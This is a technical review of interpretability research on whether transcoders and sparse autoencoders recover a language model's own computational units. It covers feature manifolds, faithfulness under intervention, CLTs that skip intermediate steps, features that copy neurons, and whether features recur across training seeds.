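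The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than lying along one direction, even though a linear probe could predict the count very accurately, with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. Changing the activations only within those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

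The dictionary represented this curve with ten features. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated the position between them. Together the ten features reproduced the curve closely, apart from slight kinks. A curve therefore need not leave much error, but it makes the number of features hard to interpret, because the same structure can be described as ten features or as one continuous quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

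In principle, curves could also stop larger dictionaries from finding rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a choice about where to use each additional unit. If n units on a curve leave an error proportional to n^−β, the next unit used there reduces the error by an amount proportional to n^−(1+β). If the i-th most common ordinary feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), using a unit to learn it reduces the error by an amount proportional to that frequency.

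Training should assign units wherever they reduce the error most, so these two amounts should stay roughly equal. If β is smaller than α, the benefit of covering the curve in finer steps falls more slowly than the benefit of finding more ordinary features, and the curve takes up a growing share of the dictionary. The number of ordinary features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the dictionary's total number of units. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one of the researchers' simulations, a single common curve took up so much of a 100-million-unit dictionary that it found just 3 million features.

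It is unclear whether this happens in language models. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that dozens of units could be useful. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, extra units soon stopped helping. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes covered the character-count curve with features that had very similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not keep adding units to it. Some features did split, with three covering roughly the same range but responding differently to the width of the line. These features came from a crosscoder, a dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers, so CLTs might behave differently.

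This makes it hard to interpret the steady fall in error as CLTs grow. The larger CLTs may be learning rare features, as the reconstruction view predicts, but they could also lower their error by dividing up curves or memorizing interference. One test would be to count the features in a larger CLT that have no counterpart in a smaller one. Bart Bussmann and others made this kind of comparison for SAEs and, as Engels and colleagues describe it, found that the larger SAEs had learned some entirely new features along with narrower versions of old ones.

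## Whether the replacement works by the same steps as the model

One program might multiply whole numbers by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Both always give the right answer, so comparing their outputs wouldn't tell them apart, but changing a number partway through would. Adding 1 to a running total changes the answer by 1, while adding 1 to the tens digit of a partial product changes it by 10. Researchers similarly disturb the replacement and the original model and compare the results to see whether the two take the same steps, a property called mechanistic faithfulness.

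Transcoders have to match every layer's output, so they have less room to diverge from the model's steps than a copy trained only on final answers, but they still have some. Suppose a model's fourth MLP computes that a city is in Denmark, and its ninth computes from that that the currency is the krone. A PLT has to produce the Denmark vector at layer 4 and the krone vector at layer 9. But the city is still represented in the residual stream at layer 9, so the ninth transcoder could produce the krone vector from the city without using the country. In a CLT, a feature that detects the city at layer 4 could even write the krone vector directly to layer 9.

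### Disturbing the model and its copy

Ameisen and colleagues ran three kinds of test on their 18-layer model. In the first, they removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the attribution graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

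In the second test, the researchers removed one feature and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed, as a share of its original value. They then compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), was 0.72 over 20 prompts. Few pairs had high influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. However, the test ignored signs, so a pair could count as a match even if one feature excited the other in the graph but suppressed it in the experiment.

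Some of the agreement is also nearly guaranteed. In the earlier two-layer example, changing feature A's activation from 2 to 0 removes 2 × (0, 1) from the stream, so feature B's input falls from 3.5 to 1.5. This would happen however the model worked, because B's input is a dot product with a vector that the experimenter has changed by a known amount. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects between features almost have to match the graph when attention is frozen.

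The graph implies that the first number in the final vector will then fall from 6 to 4. This prediction is the informative one because it depends on how the model's own second MLP responds. The correlation of 0.72 covers direct and indirect effects together, so it probably somewhat overstates how reliable the graphs are about these later steps.

The third test compared the whole original model with the whole local replacement model. The researchers made the same change in both and measured how each model's internal vectors shifted. They pushed the residual stream along a feature's encoder vector, pushed it in a random direction, or changed an earlier feature. They froze attention patterns in both models, so the test did not measure any effect on where the models attend.

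One layer after the change, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the copy seems to get the size of the effect about right at this layer, and most of the discrepancy is in the direction.

The discrepancies compound over several layers. The direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization explains much of the error in size. Suppose a disturbance doubles the length of the stream without changing its direction. The original model rescales the stream before the next layer uses it, so that layer's input does not change. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, so its next layer gets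 an input twice as large. This kind of error comes from how researchers build the local model, so we can learn little about the features from it.

The results across dictionary sizes are a bigger problem for the reconstruction view. If larger CLTs came closer to the larger sparse network, they should respond more like the original model. Instead, the direction of their responses was about as accurate as in smaller CLTs, with signs of getting slightly worse in the largest, and the magnitude was clearly less accurate. The larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error, so at least in this model, matching the MLP outputs more closely did not make the CLTs respond more like it.

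PLTs had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. The squared error of PLTs was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over the following layers. If CLTs in this model often skipped steps that the model takes, we might expect them to do clearly worse than PLTs on this test, but they didn't.

### Pushing features below zero

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature had no effect in most cases. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed individually. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features.

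Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem. To change the model's output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, although features are never negative in normal use. They suspect this was necessary because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. If a group of features carries 60% of a signal, and error nodes or unnoticed features carry the rest, setting the group to zero leaves 40% of the signal in place. Cancelling the whole signal requires setting the group to about −0.67 times its original value.

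The effect is also weaker because researchers change what a feature writes only up to a chosen layer. They leave its later writes alone because changing those too would fix every MLP output in advance and leave nothing to test. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", reversing the one feature that promotes "A" in the second position had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect.

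Larger pushes are weaker evidence, however, because they put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, and a big enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Experiments are more convincing when the graph predicts a specific new answer.

One of these experiments used the sum 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, as expected from the graph's separate path for rough size, and the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 = 12 would suggest 92. The experiment is better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule for the last digit.

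An experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, began with a feature that seemed only to promote the word "green". Its connections to later features suggested it had more to do with the code for green used in web pages. Pushing the feature's activation below zero changed the model's answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The experimenters had chosen this question because of the feature's connections, so the result is some evidence that these connections reflect the model's own.

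### A feature for a repeated data point

Nobody knows in advance which steps a language model uses, so Olah studied a layer whose steps are known. It computes the absolute value of each number xᵢ in a list, using the two-neuron formula given earlier, yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). Most inputs were zero, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained to imitate this layer learned almost exactly the two units per input that the formula describes.

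Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated point p had a 1 in its first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which responds to p and writes p, although the original layer has no such unit. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs also rotated so that they no longer responded to p.

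As with the colored shapes, the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined feature. Three ordinary features, each writing a vector of length 1, have a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1) = 2.28 (with c and λ set to 1). A single feature that writes all of p has a length of √3 and a penalty of only 0.94. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether the extra feature appeared. Text is full of repeated passages, such as license terms and boilerplate. A language model may well memorize some of them, in which case a transcoder should have features for them too. But a transcoder can also memorize a passage that the model did not.

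The false feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. Take λ = 1 and b = 2, so that the feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and suppose the ordinary features stay off near p. If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.8, the original layer outputs 1, 0.8 and 1 in the first three places. The transcoder outputs 0.8 in all three, because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

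The Jacobian shows this difference directly:

| | Original layer near p | Transcoder near p |
|---|---|---|
| Response of y₁ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response of y₂ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response of y₃ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's remedy, called Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the false feature would add 6 at p. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive for a real model, whose layers have thousands of inputs and outputs. Instead, one can multiply both Jacobians by the same random vector v and compare the results:

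‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

The average of this over many random vectors is proportional to the full difference, and each product takes little compute. With this term in the loss, the memorizing feature disappeared, although the features for the three inputs involved were still slightly rotated.

A transcoder could artificially match a layer's Jacobian by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these would change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the output or to the sparsity penalty. Olah doesn't want a perfect match anyway, because part of a real layer's Jacobian should come from interference. Existing transcoders are far from a perfect match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured a similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B.

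### Skipping the middle step

Olah's example involves one layer, so it applies to PLTs as well as CLTs. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a problem specific to CLTs. They set the weights of a small two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and a XOR b is true when a and b differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

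e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second MLP has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly using only eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four responded when one of the pairs matched, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. A PLT trained on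 the same network did learn the second step, with a second-layer feature that read only e, f, g and h.

This happens because the CLT's penalty is lower for one merged feature than for separate features. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, the values e, g and i should all be 1. Suppose a first-layer feature already writes e and g, so its decoder has a length of √2 and its penalty is 0.89. If it also writes i, the penalty rises by 0.05, to 0.94. A separate second-layer feature for i would add 0.76, about fifteen times as much. A PLT can't merge the features this way, because its first-layer features can't write to the second MLP's output.

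Does the skipped step matter if the answers are the same? A simple lookup shows where they stop being the same. Take four units, one for each choice of signs in

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

and add up their outputs. When both pairs differ, one unit gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the rest get nothing. When only one pair differs, the largest value before the ReLU is 2 − 3 = −1, so the total is zero. The lookup therefore agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. It goes directly from the inputs to the answer, as the trained CLT does, but the two come apart from the network under other conditions.

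| Test | Two-step network | Four-unit lookup |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 inputs of 1 and −1 | 1 in the four true cases, otherwise 0 | Same |
| a = 2, b = −1, c = d | 1 | 0 |
| a = c = 1, b = d = −1, with e held at 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, a − b is 3, so e is 2 and i is 2 − 1 = 1. The network treats one unusually large difference as if it were two ordinary ones. In the lookup, the largest value is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so someone relying on it would predict the wrong answer for an input unlike the training data. In the third row, the same person would conclude that the intermediate value e has no effect on the answer, when it does.

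Lange and colleagues describe their network as extremely small and acknowledge that it may not be representative of language models. It is also unusually favorable to shortcuts, because the lookup needs four units and the network itself has five neurons. With ten pairs instead of two, a two-step network would need 21 neurons and a lookup would need 1,024 units. But the penalty counts active units, and only one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. A CLT with millions of features has room for many lookups of this size, and larger CLTs have room for more.

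The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. If the lengths are added inside the tanh, having the existing feature write i raises its penalty from 0.89 to 0.98, still a far smaller increase than using a new feature would bring. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, adding the lengths made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Giving each layer its own tanh term would completely remove the advantage of reusing a feature. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

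### Early layers in real models

If CLTs skip steps in language models too, a larger share of their active features should be in the early layers than in PLTs. Lange and colleagues tested this by training both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which they also trained jointly across layers, the number of active features was similar from layer to layer.

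They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT and public PLTs on several dozen prompts, including memorized passages, handwritten examples and sentences from the internet. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the positive contribution came from features in the first two layers. In the PLT graphs, the contribution built up roughly evenly with depth. Different groups had trained these dictionaries, so the choice between CLT and PLT may not explain the whole difference.

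The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B that can use more features in some layers than in others. It used the most in the middle, peaking at about 14 in layer 16. But it also used nearly 14 in layer 3, even though that layer's output is easy to reproduce, and fewer than one on average in the last of the 36 layers. Features from earlier layers help reproduce the outputs of the last layers. This matches the incentive that Lange and colleagues describe, but most of the CLT's features are not concentrated in the first layers.

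The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behavior. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes a line of the MIT software license, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The PLT graph contains features that promote forms of the word "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with a small amount of memorization. The CLT graph connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers and has no counterpart to the verb-list features, which suggests that the model memorized the passage.

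Lange and colleagues have some evidence that the verb-list features reflect something real. The features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls. When the researchers pushed the features moderately negative, the model continued the license with "selling" instead of "sell", and it shifted to the same verb form on a license they had made up. But a single missing feature could be an ordinary gap in one dictionary. The researchers also allow that the CLT could be right and the PLTs could be inventing intermediate structure, since nobody knows how the model completes the line. Olah's toy model shows that PLTs can also invent features.

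*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary result from public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of its output a CLT feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble any of the model's neurons, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers examined. This could mean that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest. It could also mean that the model spreads one unit of the larger sparse network across neurons in several layers, since the CLT feature for that unit should then also write to several layers and resemble no single neuron.

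### When merging layers is legitimate

Researchers developed CLTs to merge work that a model spreads across layers, so some concentration in early layers is intended. Ameisen and colleagues defend merging when successive layers only amplify the same information, as in the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features described earlier. Merging makes a graph easier to read and less fragile. If a PLT had a 90% chance of containing the right feature at each of seven steps, the whole chain would be complete only 48% of the time, and one missing feature would make it impossible to trace the path further back.

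Merging complicates experiments. If a merged feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the model may compute the layer 3 part from the layer 2 part. Adding both by hand would then count the same effect twice. This is one reason Ameisen and colleagues restrict how they intervene.

The Copenhagen prompt may also be a case where merging goes too far. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this loop exists in the model, the CLT is unfaithful here. The PLT graph doesn't prove that it does, since PLTs are also only approximations.

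Lange and colleagues propose a way to separate the two cases. If a layer writes in the same direction as the one before it, it is probably strengthening the same feature. If it reads one direction and writes a very different one, it is probably computing something new, and the replacement should show that as a separate step. They also suggest blocking what one layer passes to the next. The model's behavior should survive this if the layers contribute to the same feature side by side, but break if they carry out a real sequence of steps. This second test doesn't suit amplification well, because each layer reads what the last one wrote, so blocking it would weaken the signal even though the signal's meaning never changes.

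The hypothesis of a larger sparse network does not specify how many layers that network has. A model may need seven Copenhagen features only because its residual stream keeps growing and old information fades. A network without that constraint could use just one, so a CLT that merges the seven may be closer to the larger network even though it doesn't follow the model's steps. This defense doesn't apply to the Denmark feature, because Copenhagen and Denmark are different things, and a network with a unit for each would still need the connections between them.

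## Whether the recovered units are the model's own neurons, and whether they recur

Elhage and colleagues expected some features in a real model to have their own neurons, so a transcoder feature that copies a neuron doesn't count against the hypothesis. But if those copies produce most of the transcoder's output, and the other features change whenever someone retrains the transcoder, it has recovered little of the larger network.

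### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the neurons and 40 new pairs for testing them. They measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.

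The researchers score a circuit, here a set of neurons, in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of the gap that remains when they fix everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when they fix the circuit instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both scores, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

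This result depended on two changes of method. The simpler one was to measure neuron activations before the down-projection, the matrix that turns them into the MLP's output vector. Each neuron contributes to all 4,096 numbers in that vector, so a circuit made of output numbers may need thousands of them to keep one neuron's contribution. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller.

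The researchers also changed how they chose the neurons, replacing the usual method, integrated gradients, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages a neuron's effect on the answer over several points between two versions of the input. It is noisy in deep models and needed ten backward passes here. RelP needs only one. It treats the model as linear around the current input by freezing attention patterns, normalization divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function.

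We can see why freezing helps by looking at a single neuron. Many models use SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at x = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the input no credit for the output. RelP freezes σ(x) at its current value of 0.22 and treats the function as the line 0.22x, which assigns the whole −0.28 to the input. RelP also halves the gradient where two quantities are multiplied. Without halving, multiplying 2 by 3 would give each number credit for the full product of 6, for a total of 12.

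The researchers used these approximations only to choose neurons and tested the circuits in the original model. But the model just had to choose between two forms of a verb in sentences built from four templates. Fixing the other neurons at their averages also preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to carry the information that differs between them, which is far less than it would need to write the sentence.

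Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the group for Texas, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Some neurons evidently have clear roles, at least in a given context. The researchers acknowledge that circuits of this size are still too large to interpret easily.

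### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Neurons also do well on general tests of interpretability. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with features from public SAEs and transcoders. In one test, a language model described a feature and then used the description to predict when the feature would be active. Transcoder features scored 0.79, SAE features 0.78, and neurons 0.77 when only the ten strongest at each token counted as active. Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.68, so a large part of each score depends little on what the model learned.

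Most of the transcoder's features did not closely match any single neuron. Ye and colleagues compared each feature's decoder vector with the output directions of the neurons in the same layer. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had none above 0.3. In a small sample, 28% of the features that matched no neuron responded to a recognizable concept. The researchers could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the model does not have.

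*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives a different impression by looking at how often features are active. Its definition of a match takes account of how neurons work in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, where each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

a = σ(g) · u

Here g is the dot product of the input with the neuron's "gate" vector, u is the dot product with its "up" vector, and σ is now a function that is near zero when g is negative and close to g when g is large. A neuron is strongly active mainly when g is large and positive and u is far from zero. The input that activates the neuron most strongly lies along the sum of the two vectors when u is positive and along their difference when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these cases as separate features, so they count the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B as 20,480 features.

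They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. This is very unlikely to happen by chance. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the best match among 20,480 random directions would usually be below 0.1. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features formed a distinct cluster.

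The table shows neuron features two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, in dictionaries of about 262,000 features.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features on average, so a small part of the dictionary accounts for most of its activity. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons per layer while the dictionary stays the same size. Some neurons also have several copies. The 27B dictionary has about 97,000 neuron features for a layer that has 43,000 neurons when each sign is counted separately.

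The copies are inexact. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as the neuron it copies, so the transcoder seems to keep the neuron's strong activations and drop many weaker ones.

Neuron features also appear in behaviors that researchers had already studied. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular ranges of character counts. Of the eight clearest features of this kind in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven follow the activity of a single neuron.

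The results for addition in Llama 3.1 8B are less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 87 features in layer 18 that write to directions used for addition. Removing the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard those 24 as artifacts of training, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The 24 seem to matter once the others are gone, perhaps because they carry some of the same information.

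### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

Replacement models that keep only the most active neurons have performed poorly, which suggests that neurons are not good units. Ameisen and colleagues found that thresholded neurons did much worse than CLTs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar failure in Gemma 3 4B when keeping only the strongest neurons at each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer. The error was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

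Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained matrix after each sparsified MLP:

ŷ = W y + b

Here y is the output of the kept neurons. The matrix changes the directions the neurons write in, but not the inputs they respond to. With this correction, the sparsified MLPs had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, so the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs much more accurately. This pattern held across several models.

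The two measures can disagree because later layers use some parts of an MLP's output more than others. Suppose the output is (1, 10) and later layers use only the first number. A copy that outputs (0, 10) has a squared error of about 1% of the output's squared length, but it loses everything that later layers use. A copy that outputs (1, 5) has an error of about 25% but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

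Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior. In support of this, adding further terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. But the comparison favors neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the matrix partly to lower KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct outputs. A transcoder with the same kind of correction might also predict better. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of what matters to the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best possible units.

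Some transcoders also keep an advantage over neurons in attribution graphs. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B had higher replacement scores than neurons, but the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained did not. A transcoder feature may combine several neurons that would otherwise appear as separate nodes.

### How features respond to small changes

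The Jacobian gives a more direct test of whether features follow the layer's own computation. Each active transcoder feature adds a simple matrix, formed from its encoder and decoder vectors, to the transcoder's Jacobian. One can add up the matrices for any group of features and take the cosine similarity between the total and the MLP's Jacobian, treating each as one long list of numbers.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neuron features alone scored about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, while the other features scored about 0.05. The same number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models they tested.

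This is some of the strongest evidence that non-neuron features do not reflect the layer's computation. But the test penalizes features spread over several neurons. Suppose ten active neurons together carry one unit, their input directions are mutually orthogonal, and so are their output directions. The layer's Jacobian is the sum of ten matrices, one for each neuron. A single feature could read all ten inputs and write all ten outputs, and it would be correct whenever the inputs rise and fall together. But its Jacobian would also connect each input to the other nine outputs, so its similarity to the layer's Jacobian would be only 1/√10, or about 0.32, while ten neuron features would score 1.

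By the same arithmetic, a unit scoring 0.05 would be spread over 400 neurons, so this disadvantage probably explains only part of the gap. Olah's warning about Jacobian matching also applies, because part of a real layer's response should be interference that a clean copy leaves out. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured responses only to very small changes. Suppressing the non-neuron features one by one in the original model would show more directly whether they matter.

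### Training the same dictionary twice

The fourth prediction was that independent attempts to build the larger network would find the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by comparing SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too. In SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were.

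Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear description does not show that another run would find the same feature. Overlap fell as the SAEs got wider and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

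*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* repeats the test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using 64 active features per token. The last column below, calculated from the others, is the number of shared features that do not match a neuron.

| Features in dictionary | Shared between two seeds | Neuron features | Both | Shared but not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
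| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide little more than doubled the number of shared features. At a million features, about 22,000 (2%) recurred. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that this is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if each neuron is counted once for each sign, so the widest dictionary offers few more reliable units than the model already has.

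The two sets are different despite their similar totals. More than half of the shared features in the widest dictionary do not match a neuron, and their number grew about fivefold across the sweep. This growth is slow for so much extra width, but we would expect it if wider dictionaries gradually recovered rarer units.

The wider dictionaries may also have had too little training. The standard recipe trains for 15,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. With 64 features active per token, an average feature in the narrowest dictionary would be active nearly a million times during training, compared with about 30,000 times in the widest.

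Changing the training method has a much larger effect. In a JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred between seeds, but only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron, which is more than twice the number of neurons in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features represent. The claim that reliable features are mostly neurons holds for most of their TopK transcoders, but not for this JumpReLU transcoder.

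A feature that fails to recur may still reflect something in the model. Suppose one dictionary has three features that point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a second dictionary has the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Both sets cover the plane equally well, but the best match between them has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. About half of the features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a close match in at most 5% of them. The unstable features from one run lay in nearly the same subspace as those from another. SAEs trained on a toy dataset with 20 true features confined to a plane recovered the plane but learned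 different directions within it.

Reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing unstable features barely affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them because they were active less often. The share of features that were unstable fell with more training but leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those SAEs' features recurred, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than a plausible description is. Gerasimov and colleagues studied SAEs, and the other tests here used SAEs or per-layer transcoders, so it is unclear how often CLT features recur.

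### Features that stay near their starting point

One reason for the differences between runs may be that many features hardly learn. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the encoder vectors of two TopK transcoders, each with about 262,000 features, before and after training. Neuron features ended almost at right angles to their starting directions. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, far above the 0.02 expected for unrelated directions. A feature that keeps much of its random starting direction will probably not reappear in a run with a different start.

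In a JumpReLU transcoder with similar starting weights, most features that were still active had moved far from those weights, including features that did not match neurons. Whether features stay near their starting weights therefore depends partly on the training method.

A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features can stay near their random starting directions and still do well on standard tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) forced each decoder vector to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, one of these restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. In another such pair, automated descriptions of the features scored 0.88 and 0.90. The restricted SAEs also did about as well as ordinary ones at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. The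 researchers suggest that training may improve reconstruction mostly by making small adjustments to a large set of random directions.

In neuron initialization, Shabalin and Piotrowski start each encoder vector at the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, plus a little noise, and start the decoder at zero. In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, the share whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%. Training reached about the same loss faster and left fewer features permanently inactive.

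On its own, the rise in encoder similarity is weak evidence about the model, because features that start as neurons will still resemble them if they barely move. The decoders are more informative because they started at zero, and most came to point roughly in the direction that a neuron writes. But this alignment was often loose, and in a similar dictionary, 69% of features still failed the stricter definition of a neuron feature.

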